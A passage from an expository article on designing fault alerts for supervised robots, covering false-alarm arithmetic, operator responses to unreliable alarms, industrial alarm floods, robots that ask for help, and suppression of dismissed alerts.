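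A better detector that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught 95% of faults would produce about one alert per shift, with a precision of about 49%. Raising the threshold on the old detector would give a precision of about 42%, but it would miss 27 of the 100 faults instead of five.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can give mostly false warnings. Experience with other technologies suggested that drivers dislike false warnings.

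The same arithmetic applies to detectors for learned policies. FIPER detects 91% of failures and raises false alarms on 35% of successful runs. At those rates, about 22% of alarms would be true if one run in ten failed, but fewer than 3% if one run in a hundred did. Researchers need plenty of failures to test a detector, so the share of true alarms they measure is likely to be higher than in a warehouse where the robot nearly always succeeds.

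Harmless anomalies, such as the warehouse robot's new route, lower the precision further. A supervisor who walks over to look will probably count the alert as a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues warn that many such alerts can overload the operator.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

An alarm with low precision can still have the right threshold. At a precision of 4.5%, there are about 21 false alarms for each true one. If each false alarm takes the supervisor a minute and a missed fault could crush somebody's hand, it is worth spending 21 minutes on false alarms to catch one fault.

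Decision theory turns this comparison into a rule. Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the detector has examined the readings. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the readings are if there is a fault than if there isn't. Multiplying the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of a fault in light of the readings. Staying silent risks the cost of a miss, and sounding the alarm risks the cost of a false alarm. If correct outcomes cost nothing, the alarm should sound when

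likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

If *p* = 0.001 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 999 × 0.01, or about 10. The alarm should sound when the readings are at least ten times more probable with a fault than without one, which is the same as sounding whenever the probability of a fault, given the readings, exceeds 1 in 101. For the detector with a d′ of 3.7, this rule gives a detection rate of 89%, a false alarm rate of 0.67% and a precision of about 12%.

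The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to obtain. The loss from a miss is an average over everything from a late parcel to a serious injury, and a company with a new robot has few records of either. The rare injuries may account for most of the average. The value of *p* is uncertain for the same reason, and when faults are rare, overestimating either *p* or the loss from a miss by a factor of two shifts the threshold by about the same amount. The loss from a false alarm includes the operator's time and whatever goes wrong elsewhere while the operator is checking.

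Even in a laboratory game with fixed scoring, the penalties can differ from what the designer intended. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), 125 students each acted as a drone operator for 100 ten-second trials. They could earn up to 10 points per trial for using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair, and up to 5 for reporting any person visible in four aerial images. An automated aid indicated whether a person was present. Participants could check by switching to the images, but then they could not see the tracking display.

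Checking an alarm makes sense when its precision is in a middle range. If nearly all alarms are true, the operator can simply act on them, and if nearly all are false, the operator can ignore them. In the game, a correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost none, so by Schuler's formula, checking would be worthwhile only if the precision was above *K*/5 and below 1 − *K*/5, where *K* is the number of points lost by checking. Schuler had tried to balance the points lost and gained by checking, but participants scored 3.97 points less on the tracking task when they checked. With *K* = 3.97, the precision would have to be above 79% and below 21% at once, so checking was never worthwhile. The estimate of *K* is rough because participants chose when to check, but they clearly lost more points by checking than Schuler had planned.

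The rule also treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, but people may respond less to an alarm that is often wrong. The table shows how much this could matter for the detector with a d′ of 3.7. Costs are per 100,000 windows, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss 100, so having no alarm would cost 10,000. The last column assumes the operator responds to a random share of alerts equal to their precision.

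| False alarm rate | Faults detected | Alerts per shift | Precision | Cost if the operator acts on every alert | Faults acted on if the response rate equals the precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 10 | 4.5% | 2,500 | 4% |
| 0.67% | 89% | 3.7 | 12% | 1,770 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 0.8 | 42% | 2,820 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 0.3 | 83% | 5,090 | 41% |

If the operator acts on every alert, a false alarm rate of 0.67% is best, as the rule predicts. But if the operator's response rate equals the detector's precision, the operator acts on the most faults when the false alarm rate is 0.01%, even though the detector then misses half the faults. Real operators are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, and those who can tell which alerts are serious will do better. Still, the best threshold for a detector and a person together may be stricter than the best one for the detector alone. *Dual-Task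 Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites a similar result from Sorkin and Woods (1985): a person with an alarm could do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss and colleagues (1995) studied how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. Most participants responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. According to Schuler, just under 10% used an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring alarms that were true 25% of the time and responding to those that were true 75% of the time.

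Probability matching is a poor strategy when ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one and the operator has no other information. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is correct 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Researchers still disagree about whether matching results from a cognitive limitation or is a sophisticated response to uncertainty.

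People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested this in four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, in which the precision of the alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants who couldn't check often ignored alarms with low precision, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Participants who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they ignored more again when their other task became more demanding. A camera view that lets a robot's operator check alarms may therefore help less at busy times.

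Schuler's drone experiment also shows how the base rate affects people's behaviour. In all five groups, the aid detected 80% of the people in the images and gave false alarms on 40% of trials without a person. A person was present in 10% to 50% of trials, depending on the group, so the aid's precision varied from 18% to 67%. In the last quarter of the session, without checking, participants in the group with 18% precision acted on 6% of alarms and ignored 36%, while those in the group with 67% precision acted on 54% and ignored 2%.

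The group with 18% precision had ignored only 8% of alarms in the first quarter. This looks like alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many alerts that needed no action, but participants may simply have learned that the alarms were usually wrong. Ignoring the alarms was the best strategy under the scoring rules, and participants' accuracy on alarm trials rose from 73% to 86%. If people have learned to ignore alarms, the alarms need to be more precise, whereas tiredness might also call for breaks or shorter shifts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of alerts while holding precision constant.

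Distrust of one alarm may also spread to others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice asked 36 people to monitor two gauges, each with an aid of different reliability, during a simulated drone flight. Participants did not seem to judge the two aids entirely separately. If robot operators do the same, a battery alarm that is often wrong could make them slower to respond to a reliable collision alarm.

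These experiments used simulations, and many of the participants were students. Schuler cites work with an agricultural vehicle simulator suggesting that experts are less likely than novices to follow imperfect automation, especially when they can do the task themselves. More recently, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warned that too many reports or false flags can lead people to ignore a robot's error reports. Their warning fits the earlier evidence, but they did not test it.

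### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses can affect people in different ways. Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguished compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well when no alert sounds. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are true, and reliance only on how often silences are correct. A warehouse supervisor might respond quickly to every alert but still walk the aisles during silences because the alarm has missed faults before.

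The experiments only partly support this separation. Dixon and Wickens (2006) asked people to fly a simulated aircraft and watch for system failures, with an aid that made five false alarms or five misses alongside ten correct detections. The two kinds of error had largely independent effects. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared groups with no aid, a perfect aid, or a 60% reliable aid that made either only false alarms or only misses. According to Schuler's summary, misses reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. The group with false alarms also did worse on a separate tracking task than both the group with misses and the group with no aid.

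False alarms may reduce reliance because people judge the aid as a whole. A supervisor who has walked across the warehouse for nothing several times may also start to doubt that silence means nothing is wrong. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether reliance and compliance are independent in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Schuler lists their study among those in which false alarms affected more than compliance.

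Other results suggest that misses can be at least as harmful. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots tracked a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. They did better on both tasks with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that acting on alarms without checking fell by about 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Relying on silences without checking fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. They concluded that people react more strongly to misses. However, the share of wrong alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences had increased 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people notice proportional changes in the error rate, the two reactions are about equally strong.

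Schuler combined results from 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which participants did another task while using an imperfect aid. On average, each 10-point rise in precision was associated with a 7-point rise in the share of alarms that people followed without checking. Each 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct was associated with a 9-point rise in the share that people relied on without checking. The difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37). The studies give no clear reason to prefer either kind of error in general, so the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error would be for the particular robot and task.

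### The 70% estimate

An alarm may be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to estimate the reliability at which this happens, using 35 results from 20 studies. They compared people's performance with and without an automated aid and fitted a regression line to the results. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, below which people on average did worse with the aid. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so other factors mattered too, and an aid with 65% reliability might help in one task while an aid with 75% reliability might do harm in another.

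The estimate is also difficult to apply to robots because it is based on overall reliability, the share of all alarms and silences that are correct. When faults are rare, the alarm is correctly silent on nearly all occasions. The warehouse detector with 4.5% precision has an overall reliability of 98%, and an alarm that never sounds would score 99.9%. We can't judge from either figure whether a supervisor would benefit from the alarm. Overall reliability is more informative in laboratory tasks, which usually include many more faults so that researchers can observe enough responses.

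Schuler's meta-analysis also produced a figure near 70%. When precision was below this level, people checked alarms more often than they followed them without checking, and above it the reverse was true. Schuler notes the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's estimate, but their estimate used a different measure. The new figure also describes what people choose to do, and doesn't show whether they would be better off without the alarm. The data on checking alarms came from only three articles.

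In Schuler's own experiment, overall reliability did not predict performance well. The groups with 62% and 64% reliability scored higher on the two tasks combined than those with 66%, 68% and 70%. This may be partly because the higher-scoring groups had fewer people to find, and participants lost points for the time they took to report each one. The experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't confirm or refute the 70% estimate.

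Organisations that want a minimum standard also need to agree on how to measure accuracy. In a technical note, the Federal Aviation Administration sought such a standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, and observed that the same software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the method of analysis. When a robot company gives a figure for reliability, it should therefore also state the base rate, the length of each window and what counts as a true alert. To learn whether an alarm helps, the company can compare how many faults operators catch with and without it, and measure how well they do the rest of their work.

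### Alarms that state a likelihood

An alarm with a single threshold sounds the same whether a score is just above the threshold or far above it, so the operator cannot tell how strong the evidence is. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as "possible fault" and "almost certain fault". In principle, an operator can respond at once to the strongest alerts and check the weaker ones when there is time.

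Sorkin and colleagues (1988) compared a simple on/off alarm with a four-level one. Participants tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a display of numbers, and the alarm used either speech or visual signals. In Schuler's summary, the four-level alarm improved results only when the tracking task was difficult. This may be because the extra levels help people decide where to direct their attention, and people with an easy task can check everything. The experiment included about 8,000 trials but only six students, so it is weak evidence about how operators in general would respond.

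Later tests found limited benefits. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) gave participants a graded visual alarm for identifying possible submarines on a simulated radar. The alarm changed where participants looked and how willing they were to report a submarine, but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave both a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Participants used this help less efficiently than people working in pairs use each other's, and their performance was close to that predicted by the least efficient models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements.

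Designers can also tell operators how reliable the alarm has been overall, without grading each alert. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues (2020) in which 60 people did the same drone task with one of three kinds of information about the aid. The first group learned its overall reliability, the second learned its detection rate and how often it stayed silent when there was nothing to detect, and the third learned what share of its alarms and silences were correct. The third group performed best. With the less reliable aid, for which 92% of silences were correct, this group relied on 85% of silences without checking in the second half of the experiment, compared with 49% in the first group and 36% in the second. Knowing the share of correct alarms and silences saves people from having to combine the detection rate with the base rate in their heads.

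That calculation is hard even for professionals. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities, but in 46% when it came as counts of patients. A robot's interface could use counts too, by showing that 2 of the last 44 alerts were true.

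However, Schuler's second test found that telling people how reliable an alarm was had no significant benefit for their overall score. One group of 26 people learned what share of the alarms and silences were correct, a second group of 26 received the same information as counts, and a third group of 26 received none. The informed groups adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, but the uninformed group caught up. All participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, which is rare outside a laboratory. A warehouse supervisor may never find out that the alarm missed a fault, so stated reliability might help the supervisor more than it helped the participants.

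A stated likelihood helps only if it is accurate and the operator believes it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants in a simulated warehouse correct or incorrect statements about an aid that was 75% reliable. Over two or four days, these statements did not change how much participants complied with the aid or relied on it. Experience with the aid may have influenced participants more than the description did.

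Engineers can test a graded alarm by collecting all the alerts that gave, for example, an 80% chance of a fault and counting how many were correct. They need to repeat the test when the robot moves to a different site or receives new software, because either can change the base rate of faults, and therefore the correct likelihood, even if the detector works as before. The test also needs evidence from outside the robot, because a graded alarm based on the recognition software's own score would have given almost no warning about the wrong box.

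## Which alerts to hold back, combine or send

Software usually sits between the detector and the operator's screen. It delays some alerts, merges others and stores the rest in a log, where operators may never see them. This can spare operators many needless interruptions, but each rule can also hide a true alert.

Suppose a strip of plastic wrap winds round one of the warehouse robot's wheels. Within seconds the motor draws more current, the wheel slips, the robot's estimate of its position drifts, and the delivery falls behind schedule. Four detectors each raise an alarm and repeat it every second, producing about 120 alarms in half a minute. The supervisor needs only one message about the wheel.

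### Between the detector and the screen

The simplest rule is to send an alert only if the score stays above the threshold for several checks in a row. If a healthy robot's score exceeded the threshold on 2% of checks, and the checks were independent, three checks in a row would all exceed it with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Consecutive readings are rarely independent, so the real improvement is smaller. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a passing car that splashes water over a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and spoils its data for a few seconds. Three checks within half a second would all use spoiled data and could trigger an alert, but a rule that waited ten seconds would not send one.

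Waiting before sending an alert hides real events that are brief. If the robot bumps somebody's ankle and rolls on, the force reading jumps for only a tenth of a second. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2018 that operators' main protection against false alarms was a setting for how readily an alarm persists on the alert panel, and that this setting could suppress one-off true alarms. Methods that adjusted the setting automatically were brittle and could suppress the same alarms. Waiting also uses up time that people may need. For example, the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 held back its response for a second.

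A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists several remedies, including the deadband, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. For example, an alarm for a hot motor might start at 80°C and clear only below 75°C. But the deadband can hide a second fault. If the motor cools to 76°C and then heats up again for a new reason, the supervisor gets no new alert because the old one never cleared.

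Software can also replace repeated alerts with a single line and a count. This works well for the plastic wrap, but two separate events can produce the same message. A robot that drops two boxes in different aisles may send "load lost" twice within a minute. If the software treats the second message as a repeat, the supervisor picks up one box and leaves the other on the floor. The software can avoid this by merging two alerts only if the message, place and item all match.

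Grouping puts different symptoms under one cause. For example, the supervisor would see "left wheel blocked", with the current, slip, drift and delay listed underneath. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating similar components as one unit, so that the operator doesn't get a separate alert for each non-critical part. They add that this suits some measurements better than others. Loads on several processors can be added together, but a robot's wrist and elbow affect each other's motion, so monitoring only the arm as a whole loses information.

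The software also has to infer the cause, and one symptom can have several possible causes. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin list reasons why a glovebox robot might grasp a sharp object wrongly, including poor lighting, an obstructed camera, a noisy motor, a failed motor and a mistake by the person controlling it. A small correction may be enough for motor noise, while a failed motor may need repair or replacement. If the software puts the wrong cause at the top of a group of alerts, the operator could try the wrong remedy.

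Even a correct group of alerts can hide an unrelated fault that happens at the same time. If the warehouse robot's position sensor fails while the wheel is stuck, the software may list the position error as another result of the plastic. The supervisor then removes the plastic, closes the alert and sends the robot off with a failed position sensor. The software can guard against this by checking after the repair that every symptom in the group has gone.

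When several alerts remain, the software has to rank them. Severity is how bad the outcome could be, and urgency is how soon somebody has to act. A worn brake is severe but may wait until the evening, while a robot about to block a busy doorway needs attention now, although little harm will follow. A single priority number may rank both the same. Severity also depends on the setting. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that a bad grasp, which is dangerous in a glovebox, would do only superficial damage to most robot arms. An engineer who copied the warehouse robot's priorities to a glovebox robot would rank the alert for a bad grasp too low.

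Ranking can hide a true alert by keeping it at the bottom of the list. For example, if an alert about a slowly wearing wheel sensor always ranks below the day's other problems, nobody gets to it. One remedy is to raise an alert's rank the longer it stays open.

Another option is to hold an alert until the operator is less busy. Sarter (2005), citing Woods (1995), describes a paradox in which people must interrupt their work to find out whether an uninformative signal justified the interruption. Holding the alert avoids this, provided there is time. If harm is *T* minutes away and the operator needs *r* minutes to notice, understand and act, the alert can wait at most *T* − *r* minutes. For example, a robot with 40 minutes of charge left and a 10-minute trip to the charger must leave within 30 minutes. If the operator needs 5 minutes, the alert can wait at most 25.

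The estimate of *T* can be wrong, for instance because a heavy load drains the battery faster than usual. Operators are also often busy because several things are going wrong at once, and a delayed alert may identify the cause of the others. Suppose a supervisor is dealing with three lost robots, and the software delays a message that the warehouse's wireless network is failing. Seeing it immediately would have saved the supervisor most of the work.

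Finally, the software can log an item without alerting anyone. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin recommend logs for improving a system in the long run, and list speech, on-screen warnings and touch feedback among the ways to reach people directly. A log suits the worn wheel sensor as long as somebody reads it before the wheel fails. But a log can hide a real problem that looked minor at first and became serious later, so the software needs a rule for when to alert someone to a logged item, such as when a correction has doubled in a week.

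These losses accumulate across rules. If a true alert had to pass six rules, and each independently let through 95% of true alerts, only about 74% would reach the operator in time (0.95⁶). Engineers therefore need to test each rule separately and also test the whole sequence with known faults.

### Alarm floods

Refineries, gas plants and power stations had too many alarms long before robots did. The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a period with more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

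On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms and a view of the whole process, operators might have been more likely to notice an inconsistency, although fewer alarms alone would not have corrected the false valve reading.

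Operators can learn to ignore alarms even when the normal rate is far below a flood, as a second accident shows. Explosions at an Australian gas plant on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, investigators found that operators routinely ignored the control room's alarms. There were 300 to 400 alarms on a normal day, or two or three every ten minutes, and 8,500 during one incident, at about 12 a minute.

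Nuclear power stations can have even more. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident. It also lists problems that build up in quieter times, such as alarms that never clear and alarms that only report the plant's status.

Woods (1995) explained why alarms are often least useful when the most is going wrong. A technician can take a broken radio out of service and examine it at leisure, but people in a control room or an operating theatre have to find a fault while the process is still running and keep the process safe as they do so. A serious fault disturbs many parts of the process, so alarms come in cascades just when people have the least time to read them. Some alarms also report what people already know. An anaesthetist who has given a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure may hear the high-pressure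 alarm again before the drug takes effect.

Many sensible decisions can lead to too many alarms. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), describes how engineers add an alarm for each new thing that could go wrong, until the number of alarms in adverse conditions itself causes failures. In Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, an engineer who worked at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant after its 1979 accident recalls that the damaged unit had over twice as many alarms as its sister unit, and that some of them had to go behind the main panel, where operators could not see them.

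EEMUA published a guideline on alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. According to ABB, which makes industrial control systems, the EEMUA 191 benchmarks include a long-term average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. About 5% of alarms should be high priority, 15% medium and the rest low.

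Plants need both limits on the rate, because the average can be low even when many alarms arrive at once. A plant with 100 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day would average 0.7 per ten minutes and meet the long-term target. The limit on high-priority alarms is there so that operators can use the "high" label to decide what to do first, which they can't do if half of all alarms carry it.

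The evidence for the exact numbers is fairly weak. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from another maker of control systems, gives 12 alarms an hour as the long-term maximum in EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. That is double ABB's figure, perhaps because ABB's is a target and Emerson's is a maximum. Emerson also explains that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies whose staff sat on the committees. They are informed judgements, not experimental measurements of when operators begin to miss things.

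Meeting the targets is also hard. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that a site may have to cut its alarms roughly tenfold, and organisations struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what the plant is doing. Chemical Processing's engineer still considers alarm systems poor more than 25 years after the first guidance.

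Much of this experience should carry over to robots. A blocked wheel sets off a cascade of alerts, though a smaller one than a blocked pipe does. Robot companies also add detectors one at a time, and they can count alerts both over the long run and in the minutes after a disturbance. IChemE's definition of an alarm is also useful because it requires a problem that needs action from the operator. The warehouse robot's successful new route would not meet that definition, so it would belong in a log.

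The numbers may not apply here, since they are based on an operator at a control panel. A supervisor who has to walk to the robot, or watch a minute of video before answering, needs much longer for each alert. If each one takes five minutes, 12 alerts an hour take up all of the supervisor's time, and six take up half. A robot company needs to measure how long its own alerts take, including the time people need to get back to what they were doing.

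Grouping alerts by cause may also be harder for robots than for refineries. A refinery has diagrams showing which pipe feeds which tank, so engineers can work out in advance which alarms a closed valve will trigger. A detector for a learned policy may give only a score, without listing possible causes. However, a warehouse robot with several simultaneous alarms can brake first, which gives the supervisor time to find the cause. Braking helps less when a network failure makes a whole fleet request help at once.

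### Robots that ask for help

A robot can ask a question instead of only reporting that something looks abnormal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early way for robots that plan with a language model to do this. The model lists several possible next actions and gives each a score. Conformal calibration, which engineers also use to limit a detector's false alarms, sets a minimum score using examples in which people have marked the right action. If exactly one action clears the minimum, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

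For example, suppose a packer asks the warehouse robot to bring "the blue crate", and there are two. The engineers have set the minimum score at 0.2 because the right action scores at least that much in 90% of the calibration examples. The robot's options are the left crate (0.46), the right crate (0.43) and a blue box (0.11). Both crates clear the minimum, so the robot asks which one the packer wants. If new situations resemble the calibration examples, and people always answer correctly, the robot should take the right action at least 90% of the time on average.

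KnowNo does not help when the robot is confident but wrong. Because the wrong box scored 0.98, a similar rule would leave it as the only option, and the robot would not ask a question. The basic rule also does not account for whether the person is busy or how much their answer would help.

A robot can take these into account by comparing what would happen with and without help. It should ask when

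expected result with help − expected result alone > cost of the interruption

Suppose a robot is stuck behind a pallet and has a 30% chance of getting past it alone. If it fails, it loses ten minutes. An experienced supervisor would raise its chance to 90%, saving six minutes on average (0.6 × 10). If the interruption takes two minutes of the supervisor's time, and the robot's and supervisor's minutes count equally, the robot should ask for help. A new supervisor would raise the chance only to 45%, saving 1.5 minutes on average, so the robot should keep trying alone. A rule based only on the robot's uncertainty would treat both cases alike, because its uncertainty is the same in each.

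If a problem could hurt somebody and the robot predicts that asking for help won't be useful, it should stop, because a low expected benefit from asking doesn't make it safe to carry on.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to make a similar comparison. They describe earlier methods in which robots asked for help when they expected to perform worse (Chung and colleagues, 2017), when they might enter a state they could not reverse (Xie and colleagues, 2022) or when the policy was uncertain (Igbinedion and Karaman, 2024). None of these methods explicitly accounted for how much the value of help varies between situations and people. Nanavati and colleagues (2021) modelled how helpful and how busy a person was.

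The robot in the new work explores places such as tunnels and sometimes gets stuck or goes round in circles. At each step it can continue alone or alert its operator, who may place a waypoint on the map for it to follow. A neural network takes in the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since the last alert and maps of the ground nearby. It estimates the long-term value of each choice, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimate. The network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. These predictions do not trigger alerts directly, but training the network to make them improved its choices.

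Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded attempts instead of making its own. The records came from 134 runs in a simulator, and the team added simulated interventions modelled on data from 27 people. The reward had these parts:

- The robot gets +1 for each step on which it explores new ground and −1 for each step on which it doesn't.
- If the operator responds to an alert and the explored area then grows by Δ, the reward is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)). If it doesn't grow, the reward is −1.
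- If nobody responds, the robot gets −1 if it makes progress anyway and +1 if it stays stuck.

The formula for successful help gives about 6 for a tiny gain and never more than 11. If Δ is in square metres, a gain of 5 earns 10.9, so a useful intervention and an excellent one get almost the same reward. The formula also has no separate term for the operator's time. The robot loses a point for a pointless alert, but it gets the full reward for an alert that interrupts important work, as long as it moves on afterwards. The network has no measure of the operator's workload either, so it learns much more about when help is likely to work than about when the operator has time to give it.

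The robot might also have recovered without help, in which case the reward credits the operator with progress that would have happened anyway. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in the simulator, once with an intervention and once without. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0).

In simulation, the learned policy explored more area than every alternative. With expert operators it covered 232 square metres, compared with 199 for fixed thresholds, and with novices it covered 217, compared with 190. A much simpler rule asked for help whenever predicted progress was low and predicted helpfulness was not low. It covered 219 square metres with experts and 205 with novices, roughly 60% of the learned policy's gain over fixed thresholds each time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the two predictions, which engineers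 can inspect more easily than a learned policy.

Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 people to supervise Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout the sessions, participants also checked photographs of objects the robot had detected, and accepted or rejected its labels.

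| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | none | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Time to recover after an alert (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in area, number of alerts, success and workload were statistically significant, though only narrowly for the number of alerts (*p* = 0.042) and their success (*p* = 0.048). The differences in recovery time and trust were not significant. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful.

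Workload was highest without alerts. Without them, participants had to keep looking at the robot while they checked the photographs, and some said alerts saved them from doing so. For people with a second task, a moderate number of alerts may be less tiring than none.

Multiplying the averages suggests that, with fixed thresholds, about 8 alerts per session succeeded and 9 did not. With the learned policy, about 7 succeeded and 4 did not, so most of the alerts it removed were unsuccessful.

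However, the measure of success favours a system with fewer alerts. An alert counted as a success if the operator intervened and the robot made measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Alerts came about 35 seconds apart on average when there were 17 in ten minutes, and about 56 seconds apart when the learned policy sent 10.7, so the learned policy's alerts had more time to succeed. The larger explored area is stronger evidence that the policy helped, because measuring area does not favour fewer alerts in this way.

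The experiment also doesn't show how often the learned policy sent no alert when the robot needed help. The logs were not detailed enough to compare types of failure, so a policy could help the robot explore more ground overall and still miss one rare type every time. The sample was small and mostly novices, and everyone did the same exploration task. Experienced supervisors might gain less because they can tell for themselves when the robot is stuck. The outdoor study did not include the simpler rule that had done well in simulation.

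### Learning from dismissed alerts

Operators provide information about false alarms every time they dismiss an alert. Gupta and colleagues described a system that starts by showing every alert and trains a simple model on the ones the operator dismisses. The model then suppresses similar alerts. They favoured this approach because what counts as alarming depends on the situation and the operator. As of 2018, researchers had tried it in computer security but had not seriously applied it to robots.

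People dismiss alerts for many reasons. An alert may be false, or it may be true but already familiar or impossible to act on. The operator may also be too busy to check it. In an operating theatre, for example, a surgeon's electrical cutting tool can set off the noise alarm on the patient's heart monitor each time it is used, and the anaesthetist can't prevent this. A model that learned only from the anaesthetist's repeated dismissals would silence the alarm, and the anaesthetist might then miss an important one.

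Suppressing alerts that operators repeatedly dismiss can hide rare faults, even if every dismissal is correct. Suppose one in 200 alerts about a robot's gripper is true, and the software suppresses this type of alert after 50 dismissals in a row. The chance that the first 50 are all false is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the software will probably hide the alert before the operator has seen a true one. Fifty false alarms in a row are also weak evidence that this type of alert is safe to suppress, because they are compatible with almost 6% of such alerts being true.

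The number of correct dismissals required before the software suppresses an alert should therefore depend on how bad a miss would be. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth showing when its chance of being true is above 1 in 101. It would take about 300 correct dismissals and no true alerts to establish with 95% confidence that the chance is below that. For faults that could injure somebody, the required number may be many thousands, and it is simpler never to let the software suppress those alerts.

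Once the software hides an alert, the operator can't correct the mistake. If the gripper wears out and one alert in ten becomes true, the model gets no new responses to learn this from. Instrumentation Tools recommends controls to ensure that suppressed alarms become active again when relevant. For a robot, suppression could expire after a month, or whenever the robot gets new software or moves to another site.

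Jiang and colleagues' reward partly solves this problem because an unanswered alert still earns +1 if the robot stays stuck. The robot therefore doesn't learn to stay silent when an operator is too busy to respond. But this works only for failures that stop the robot's progress. A robot that carries the wrong box to the packing station is still making progress, so the reward would count an unanswered alert about the box as unnecessary.

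Operators could also give a reason when they dismiss an alert, for instance with separate buttons for "false", "already known" and "no time". Only "false" is evidence that the alert was wrong, though the operator may be mistaken. Choosing a reason takes time, so this may suit a quiet warehouse better than a busy control room.

The software can also keep showing a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide. This reveals rare mistakes more slowly than common ones. If it shows one in 20, and one in 200 is true, the operator will see about one true alert for every 4,000 that the model marks for suppression. Logging all the hidden alerts and comparing them with what happened later is more efficient. If customers return boxes from runs on which the software hid a gripper alert, the returns are evidence that the alert was true, whatever the operator thought at the time.

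## What an alert should say and show

An operator who receives an alert has to work out what it means and what to do about it. A message like "Error 417" helps very little with either, and a full page of diagnostics can be just as unhelpful if the important line is near the bottom.

### What the operator needs to know
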